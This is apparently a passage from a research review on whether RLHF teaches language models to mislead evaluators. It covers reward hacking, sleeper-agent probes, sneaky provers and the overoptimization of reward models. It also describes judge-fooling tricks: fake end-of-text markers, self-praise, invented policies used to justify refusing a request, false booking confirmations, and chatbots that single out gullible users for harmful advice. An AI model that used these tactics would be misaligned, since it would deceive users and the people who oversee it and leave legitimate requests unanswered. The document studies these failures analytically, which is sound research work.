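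The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, which is that training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests and the evaluators also wrote simple tests. A program that handles easy inputs will pass both. In one APPS problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a line. A program that considers only the previous two customers can handle every line of three and still fail on a line of 50. An evaluator who tries a few short lines will approve it. This can happen even if the model has learned nothing about evaluators.

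The other changes in the programs could also have arisen without such information. Code that crashes on ordinary inputs fails simple tests, so the reward would remove many of the mistakes evaluators looked for. The reward can't have favored code for being hard to read, because the automatic check only ran the programs, so unreadable code must have been a side effect of something else. It harmed the evaluation because people who couldn't follow a program tested it instead, and the programs had become good at passing simple tests.

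Several experiments could separate the two accounts. If the model predicts what people will test, its programs should pass evaluators' tests more often than equally simple tests that people would be unlikely to write. Researchers could also state in the prompt that a reviewer will try very large inputs, and check whether the program changes. Wen and colleagues report neither comparison. Their model received a problem description with no information about who would check the solution, so it had no basis for treating evaluators differently.

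### A probe that failed

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. They used a probing method that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

The method starts from two versions of a short exchange in which someone asks whether the model is a helpful AI, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The difference between the model's activations for the two versions gives a direction, and the method scores a program by how far the model's activations for it lie along that direction. On the sleeper agent, the method ranked a flawed program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, even after Wen and colleagues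 replaced the direction with a small neural network and searched for its best settings.

One possible reason is that the two models produce bad code in different ways. The sleeper agent has a trained behavior that switches on and off with the trigger, and a probe may detect that switch. The RLHF-trained model may be unable to solve the problem, in which case its activations might not indicate that the program is wrong. This would fit the training-pressure explanation. But the failure of one kind of probe doesn't establish that the information was missing, and the probe tested for signs of a bad program, not for a representation of the evaluator. The result more clearly shows that a detector that works on deliberately planted misbehavior may miss errors that arise through ordinary optimization.

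### Problems in the training code

The reading results depend on training that differed from what most readers of the paper would have assumed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to extend the experiment and began by re-running its code with the general reward. They reproduced the original pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The starting model that the original team had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

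A possible reason is that the code cut the passages to 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. In those cases, the model answering the question could only guess, and it could hardly write a persuasive argument for its answer without making one up.

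The reward models had even less information. The code gave them the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but not the passage. Such a reward model can give a high score to an argument that sounds right, but it cannot check whether the passage supports it. This is an extreme version of the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' theory who sees only a log file.

Chandna and colleagues repaired the setup for the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required a switch from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 8B because the newer model accepts much longer inputs. They also had the model reason before it chose an answer, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. (Their appendix gives 36% to 70% over the course of training.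 The lower starting figure is worse than guessing, so it may include responses that contained no usable answer.)

They conclude that much of the misleading behavior plausibly resulted from an unrealistic setup. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that this has happened in deployed systems, though with feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

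### The original team's reply

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They had withheld the passage to simulate people with too little time to check a long passage against every argument. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also defended the word "unintended" because they had never instructed the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception, though they accepted that intent is a matter of degree.

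The reply is persuasive about intent, because this model, unlike a sleeper agent, wasn't told to mislead anyone. It is less persuasive about realism, because the reward model that simulated the human evaluators had less information than they did. A person with three minutes and the passage can look up a quotation, but the reward model couldn't. The paper's first author pointed to an earlier study of AI debate in which the judges also lacked the full story, but according to Chandna and colleagues, those judges had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

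Both sides' accounts also conflict with the written record in places. Wen and colleagues call their method a standard RLHF pipeline, and the main text of their paper doesn't mention the missing passages. A table in the appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs and omits the passage, although Chandna and colleagues write that the paper never mentions the limited information. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the code gave the policy a shortened version, so a reader could easily have assumed that both entries were abbreviated.

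### The control trained on correctness

In another experiment in the original paper, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, rewarding them only for the right answer in the reading task and only for passing every test in programming. They then had people judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The researchers took this as evidence that their training code worked and that the imperfect rewards had caused the misleading answers.

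The control points to the reward as the source of the problem, but it can't show what was wrong with the reward. The same contrast would appear if the reward model had learned people's ordinary weaknesses or if it never received the passage.

The control in the reading task also changed two things at once. The new reward was accurate, but it did not depend on the argument, so training did not reward the model for arguing well. Evaluators found the resulting explanations unconvincing and often chose "unsure", which counted as disapproval. Poor arguments alone may explain why wrong answers fooled fewer people. A better control would use a reward model that reads both the passage and the argument and scores the argument by whether the passage supports it. The repaired experiment comes close to this, but it has no human evaluators.

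The programming task allows a better comparison because the programs came without arguments. Both rewards were based on unit tests and differed only in how many were run. Training with the full set improved correctness, and evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched whether the programs were correct. After training with only the two simplest tests, evaluators accepted many more wrong programs.

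The paper doesn't report whether the control used the shortened passages. If it did, the model became more accurate even though most passages lacked the necessary information, perhaps because the wording of a question or the opening of a story often hints at the answer. In that case, the reward model's lack of information would matter more than the policy's.

### What the repaired experiment left untested

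Chandna and colleagues write that the reward hacking in the simulation was entirely due to the missing information. Their follow-up experiment doesn't support this. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions but went back to the shortened passages and a reward model without the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return, so missing information alone wasn't enough to cause it. The older model or the original instructions must have contributed, but the researchers didn't test these separately.

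This conclusion depends on the re-examination's definition of reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while accuracy falls. The original claim was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stays near chance could still be getting better at writing convincing arguments, but only human evaluators could determine that, and the re-examination had none.

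The main repair was also tested without human evaluators. The repaired training is clearly better for accuracy, but at 72% accuracy the model still gets 28% of questions wrong, and nobody knows how convincing those errors are. Suppose the false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment. Evaluators would accept wrong answers to about 24% of all questions before training and about 20% afterward. They would be misled less often overall but would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

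The repair also made the evaluation stricter. The new instructions describe a system that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word, and they tell the reward model not to trust quotations that don't. This safeguard is sensible, but it blocks one of the main tactics in the original experiment, and many real annotators have no such tool. The estimate that 86–88% of passages were insufficient is also uncertain because it comes from a single model, which had to decide whether the shortened text settled the question unambiguously. A policy could sometimes make a good guess from text that didn't meet that standard.

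The re-examination covers the other two settings only indirectly. The task-specific reward model also lacked the passage, so the same objection applies, but nobody has repaired and re-run that experiment. The programming experiment cut off about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged denser code, which is harder for people to read. These defects are smaller than a missing passage, so the programming result is the stronger part of the human evidence, although it rests on ten evaluators and on a reward the researchers designed to be as weak as the evaluators' own checks.

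The reading results support a narrower claim than the paper makes. When a reward model can't check the facts and the policy usually has no access to them, training can produce errors that people with access to the facts are more likely to accept.

### Solutions that become harder to check

Rewarding a model for answers that are actually correct can also make its outputs harder to evaluate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school math problems. In one condition, the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

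Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. The main human study included 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgments.

The math experiment is an important comparison for the programming results of Wen and colleagues. In both experiments, people found it harder to judge the output of a model whose reward gave no credit for clarity. But the math reward didn't use human preferences or reward the model for fooling anyone. A decline in people's ability to evaluate a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to exploit them. The model may just have become harder to follow because training didn't reward clarity.

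Kirchner and colleagues then trained models with an explicit instruction to mislead. A small "verifier" model estimated whether solutions were correct, and a much larger "prover" model wrote them. Each prompt gave the prover either a helpful role, in which it had to convince the verifier with a correct solution, or a sneaky role, in which it had to do so with a wrong one. If a solution was more convincing than the average for its problem, the prover gained points when its correctness matched the role and lost points when it didn't. Less convincing solutions received a fixed penalty. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on the latest solutions, so the sneaky prover needed new errors to succeed.

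Early sneaky solutions contained obvious nonsense, and later ones were often correct except for a single step. In one late example, two roommates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 and rounds up to four gallons, so each roommate pays $100. The division is the only error. The correct quotient is 2.875, so the roommates need three gallons and each pays $75.

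In an earlier pilot, ten contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, which suggests that errors selected to fool a small model also become harder for people to find. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Practice would normally have improved accuracy, so it doesn't explain the decline, but fatigue might.

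Contractors, by contrast, judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and more often correct, though less often correct than those from the model trained on correctness alone. Pressure to convince an evaluator can improve explanations, provided that the reward also depends on the answer being correct and the evaluator keeps learning from past mistakes.

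In a third condition, the closest of the three to ordinary RLHF, the prover had no role and its only reward was the verifier's score. Its accuracy could fall below 20% as it optimized that score, even though it had started out solving these grade-school problems fairly well. As the researchers retrained the verifier over several rounds, the prover generally took longer to find answers that fooled the verifier. People's accuracy did not change significantly from round to round, but those data come from the same flawed pilot.

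The sneaky prover is the only case here in which a model was explicitly instructed to mislead, so it shows what a model can learn to do rather than what it would do by default. Even its success is compatible with the training-pressure explanation. But Kirchner and colleagues raise the possibility of something closer to evaluator modeling. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust. They suggest, but did not test, that a prover may more easily simulate the mistakes of a model similar to itself.

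### Training for persuasion

In a much larger experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to accuracy when models are trained to change people's opinions. Nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final views with those of people who had no such conversation. There is now little doubt that AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive.

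To make language models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, they scored at least 12 possible replies with this reward model and used the one with the largest predicted shift, a method called best-of-N.

For two Llama 3.1 models, selecting each reply for its predicted effect on the person increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations increased accuracy by 4.89 points but didn't make the models significantly more persuasive. Learning from persuasive conversations therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

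Two versions of GPT-4o differed much more. The version from March 2025 shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained either version for the difference to be attributed to RLHF.

False claims might have made the models more persuasive, or they might have been a by-product of something else that did. The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use fabricated information, which raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. That increase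 is too small for a strong test, but both results support the by-product explanation. Under that explanation, training rewards replies with many factual claims, and accuracy suffers because the reward doesn't depend on it.

Unlike in the experiments with right-or-wrong answers, participants reported their opinions and didn't judge whether the model's claims were true, so there is no false positive rate. GPT-4o with web search rated the claims instead, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

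The researchers also tested whether models were more persuasive when given information about the person they were talking to. Some models received each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some conditions personal details such as age and party affiliation. This added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average, and no method of personalization added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to persuade. General habits that work on most people therefore contributed far more to persuasion than the information about the individual. The comparison can't completely rule out evaluator modeling, because conversations averaged seven turns and a model without the extra information could still have inferred something about the person from what they wrote.

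## Experiments with reward models and AI judges

Paying people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training is expensive. Researchers studying how reward models fail therefore often replace the people with a stronger automatic judge, the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth. They train a weaker reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's judgments, then optimize a language model against the proxy and score its answers with both. If the proxy's scores keep rising while the gold scores fall, the language model has learned to produce a kind of answer that the proxy overrates.

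### The overoptimization curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a six-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy, once with best-of-N and once with reinforcement learning.

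The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's average score counts as zero. Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit shrinks. Researchers have to estimate both from data, separately for each method. For best-of-N, the KL divergence equals log N − (N − 1)/N.

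The next table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3 for best-of-N. It also uses an assumed proxy score of 1.2d, because Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores rose roughly linearly with d.

| N | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.16 |

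The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, which here means drawing about N = 43 responses. At N = 60,000, the proxy's score is nearly twice what it was at N = 43, but the gold score has lost most of its improvement. A developer who saw only the proxy's scores would have no reason to stop increasing N.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are again invented values, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to zero at about 55.

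Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

They give two reasons why the scores diverge, one of which is chance. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random noise, and the gold score and the noise each follow a bell curve. The answer with the highest proxy score will usually have both a high gold score and noise in its favor. If noise accounts for a third of the variance in proxy scores, each extra proxy point brings only two-thirds of a gold point on average. This slows the improvement in gold score but can't reverse it.

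The decline must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as much longer ones.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

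One of the paper's samples also shows that a gold score isn't the same as correctness. The model had to answer a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With N = 10, best-of-N returned "A sponge", which is right. With N = 100, it returned a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. But with N = 30,000, it returned a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the right answer.

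### What later measurements changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization in Direct Preference Optimization and related methods, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. Adding a correction for length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that the models were exploiting other things besides length.

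Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

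This growth is very slow. Under the formula, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000, and the other half takes 290,000 more. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Their theory also implies that how far a developer can usefully optimize, measured in KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting enough comparisons to make heavy optimization safe is therefore expensive.

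### Judges that reason before they score

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, and some let it reason in writing before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether written reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights and visible reasoning. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used its scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family. They trained the non-reasoning judges to give a score directly. They trained the reasoning judges first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then to match its scores.

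Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. As before, every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge approached the maximum training reward while its gold score eventually collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

With the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score rose too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. This would usually count as a success, because the policy had improved according to a much stronger judge that took no direct part in its training.

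The trained Llama model's answers were in fact terrible. When asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful, it refused and claimed that a platform policy prohibited writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge gave this answer a 9. Its reasoning treated the invented policy as real and concluded, "There's no adversarial content." Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of the model's outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

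The gold judge's instructions already included a check for attempts to manipulate the score. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 39.1% on difficult technical prompts and 89.6% on creative writing, where Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It used fake end-of-text markers, praised itself, and invented requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's and marked the other answer down for missing them. The Qwen policies scored much lower on the benchmark,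 so the result depends partly on the starting model.

Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers barely predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. A reasoning judge of the same size that had never imitated the gold judge's reasoning scored 85.1, but policies trained against it exploited only that judge and did badly with the gold one. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning probably also picks up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool the imitator also fools the gold judge.

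The strategy barely depends on the request, so it looks more like a fixed habit than evaluator modeling, even though a note praising the answer is pointless unless someone is grading it. The slow start and rapid rise also fit a process in which the policy produces a rewarded phrase by chance and training then makes it common. GPT-4.1's verdicts show that different judges share a weakness. They don't show that the policy adapted to a new judge, since nothing in the prompts identified the judge.

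Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models weren't powerful enough to actively manipulate a proxy. The Llama policy is much newer, but it has eight billion parameters, only slightly more than the larger of their two policies. Trial and error can evidently produce text that manipulates a judge even when the model isn't especially powerful.

### Which biases persist in reward models

The invented policies were an extreme case. Most blind spots are milder preferences that affect ordinary answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five of them, including preferences for longer answers, more paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

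Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) tested five public reward models for biases and tried to correct the ones they found. Four of the models were recent and near the top of a standard ranking. To correct the bias related to hedging, for instance, they took a reward model's average internal activations for answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure" and subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge. This gave them a direction for hedging, which they removed from the activations before the model computed its score.

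| Bias | What the reward models did | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The oldest model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them | Reduced the bias in both directions |
| Confidence | All five preferred a flatly stated wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer | Reduced the bias in all five |
| Agreement | Favored the user's wrong suggestion on 24–63% of questions they otherwise got right | Could not reduce harmful agreement without other costs, such as less helpful agreement |
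| Model style | Scores correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model | Fein and colleagues class this bias as resistant to such a correction |

Developers can overcorrect for a model's preference for long answers. The researchers tested whether models picked right answers to school math problems over wrong ones, and padded some of the right answers from about 170 words to nearly 480. The older model picked the padded right answers at a high rate but did no better than chance when the right answers were short. Several newer models, whose developers had worked to remove the preference for length, were less likely to pick a right answer when it was padded.

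The confidence bias is more relevant to misleading answers. When a right answer included a hedge, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a model to maximize such a score encourages it to leave out expressions of doubt, whether or not its answers are right. Leaving them out makes errors harder to recognize and requires no information about who will read the answers.

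The agreement figures cover only questions where the reward model ranked the right answer first when no one had suggested an answer. So ignorance doesn't explain why it preferred a wrong answer after a suggestion. Fein and colleagues think the signal for agreement overlaps with signals the reward model needs, since it should reward agreement with a user who is right.

Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a best-of-N test with 64 candidates per math question, correcting for length raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers did not train any policies against the corrected reward models, so it is unknown how well the corrections would remain effective during reinforcement learning.

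*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias at a time redirects optimization toward others. It cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that optimizing a policy to exploit only length or only sycophancy increased both. A detector trained on one exploit also recognized the other.

Detailed answers can be more useful, and people may simply like them, so a reward model that prefers longer answers isn't always making a mistake. *BiasReducer* (2026) separates the reward model's bias from human taste by using 1,000 pairs in which a person preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that picks the longer answer in such a pair isn't just reflecting that person's taste.

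### Fooling a grader and fooling a person

None of these studies establishes that optimization made answers more convincing to people. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues compared one reward model with another. Liu and colleagues compared AI judges, and the researchers were the only people who examined the outputs. Fein and colleagues compared scores with known correct answers, which measures error but not persuasion.

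The distinction matters most for the invented policies. Someone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal will notice that the request was not met. Such a refusal would be like response C in the lease example, which the reward model scored highly and the evaluator rejected. Flat assertion and agreement with the user are more likely to win people's approval too, since the reward models presumably learned to favor them partly from people's choices. This is an inference that has yet to be tested by showing the optimized answers to people.

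Only studies that score the same outputs in several ways can distinguish learning to fool a reward model or AI judge from learning to fool people. Wen and colleagues compared the training reward with human verdicts and correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues compared a verifier's scores with contractors' judgments on math problems with known solutions. The prover they trained only on the verifier's score learned to fool the verifier without clearly getting better at fooling people.

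The curve can also fail to show a real problem. If the gold model shares a weakness with human raters, an answer that exploits this weakness will score well with both the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup can't detect cases in which the labels are wrong, and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the ball.

### Best-of-N as a control

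Best-of-N helps to separate the two explanations of misleading answers because it never changes the model's weights. The model writes candidates in the same way whether N is 4 or 60,000, and learns nothing about the proxy that chooses among them. If misleading answers become more common as N grows, selection alone is responsible. Selection accounts for both the falling gold scores in Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiments and the rise in sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues measured on some prompts. Optimization can therefore produce worse answers that score better without the model learning anything new about its evaluator.

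The control rules out only learning during the experiment. A chatbot trained with RLHF might already represent its evaluator to some extent, and best-of-N could then favor answers that this representation helped produce. This is less of a concern in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, because their starting models had been trained on ordinary text and example answers but not yet with reinforcement learning.

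If evaluator modeling emerges during reinforcement learning, one might expect reinforcement learning to do more damage than best-of-N. KL divergence is not a fair measure of how much optimization each method applied, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal proxy scores and found much more similar results. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it later reached a higher gold score than best-of-N ever did. Their experiments thus show no sign that learning added a further source of harm.

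Even if reinforcement learning had a much larger effect than best-of-N, the reason might simply be that it can find answers best-of-N almost never samples. Suppose the starting model uses a certain trick once in a million responses. The chance that the trick appears is 0.1% among 1,000 candidates and about 6% among 60,000. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, so their longest runs produced over a million responses. Once such a trick appears and scores well, training makes it more likely to appear again. Training can also reward a partial version first and add the rest later, whereas best-of-N samples from the same unchanged model for every prompt.

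Reinforcement learning also carries habits from one prompt to another. A policy that earns high scores for praising its own essays may start praising its answers to coding questions too. This changes the model itself, which best-of-N can't do, but the change is only a habit. A larger effect under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N would therefore show that training did more than select among the original answers, but not that the model had learned to represent the evaluator.

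Equal effects wouldn't settle the question either, because a model could reach the same score in a different way. Aouad and colleagues found that best-of-N and an idealized form of reinforcement learning scaled alike, but this doesn't settle it because no model learned anything in either case. Their idealized version reweighted the same fixed set of responses by the formula for the optimal policy.

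A more informative experiment would compare a policy trained with reinforcement learning to best-of-N sampling from the starting model, with the two matched on proxy score. Both would get the same questions with different descriptions of who will judge the answer. Best-of-N would use the same proxy throughout, so that its selection rule didn't change with the description. If only the trained policy changed its answers to suit the judge, training would have taught it to use information about its evaluator. If neither did, a habit that doesn't depend on the judge would be enough to explain the errors.

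## Experiments with simulated users who differ in gullibility

Unlike the policies trained against reward models and AI judges, a chatbot trained on its users' ratings has some information about its evaluator, because the user also writes the messages. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated user ratings to test whether a chatbot would learn to treat users differently depending on how readily they reward bad advice.

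Companies have reasons to train on such ratings. The ratings are free to collect, and users tend to stay with a chatbot that satisfies them.

### Four kinds of conversation

| Conversation | The simulated user | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Wants support for a habit such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encouragement, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool returns an error | False confirmations, or attempts to put the user off |
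| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Advice that left out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Strong agreement, even with extreme views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, enough that the chatbot never got the same one twice. Llama also played most of the users, but GPT-4o-mini played them in the advice conversations because Llama's behavior there wasn't realistic enough.

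The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from individual good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt. They repeated the cycle with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

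Llama had already been through safety training and at the start gave almost no harmful replies outside the advice conversations. When every user rewarded harmful replies, they became common within a few rounds. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asks whether she may take medication from work and sell it. The trained model calls this borrowing, praises her plan, and suggests how to hide it.

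The booking conversations closely resemble Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error message. Users can't see what the booking tool returned, so even those who aren't gullible rate a false confirmation highly. The advice conversations are less realistic because simulated users who took the risk went on to have a good experience, which raised their later ratings.

Harmful behavior also increased in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A different training method gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

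### When few users reward bad advice

Many people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction would presumably rate honest advice above harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, and users who did not. The chatbot also received notes on each user, as if from earlier conversations. The notes suggested that gameable users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

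Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The researchers also took a model trained with 10% gameable users and compared its answers to two versions of the same user, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days and is struggling to stay awake at work. The model urges him to take a small dose if the notes about him describe him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggests exercise or meditation if they describe him as willing to examine what his addiction has done to his family.

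In another experiment, half of the users were gameable. The two groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

Williams and colleagues expect these rates to depend on how common gameable users are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gameable users rate encouragement three points higher than honest advice, and everyone else rates it three points lower. Encouragement then gets the higher rating on average whenever the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any cue that is even slightly more common among them is enough, but if only 2% are, the cue must be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. A low share of gameable users therefore gives some protection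 when the cues are ambiguous, but very little when the notes describe the user plainly.

The selection of training examples may also have given rare users a large influence. The positive examples were the top-rated sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%. If all conversations were ranked together, as in the paper's outline of the algorithm, and gameable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of users could have supplied up to about a third of them.

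Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original model, even when every user in training was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, the remaining differences disappeared. This may be because the test questions rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behavior.

### Predicting a rating or recognizing a cue

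The two restaurant owners correspond to the hurried clerk and the property lawyer in the lease example. The answers differ, but more than one explanation is possible.

The model might infer that this particular user will reward encouragement, as the evaluator-modeling explanation requires. Alternatively, training may have linked certain words in the notes to a style of answer that earned high ratings alongside those words. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a particular cue, except that nobody planted this one. A possibility between these two is that the model recognizes gullibility however the notes describe it and tends to encourage gullible people, without predicting how they will rate the answer.

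The model can't have been relying on a single phrase, because the notes varied from user to user. But the cue doesn't have to describe gullibility. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the descriptions of gullibility with signs of a favorite color, so that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gullible ones.

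If the original model had already expected gullible people to reward flattery, the descriptions of gullibility should have given it a head start. The result is therefore some evidence against that kind of inference, but it isn't decisive. Williams and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model especially careful with anyone described as gullible. This caution could have hidden a head start.

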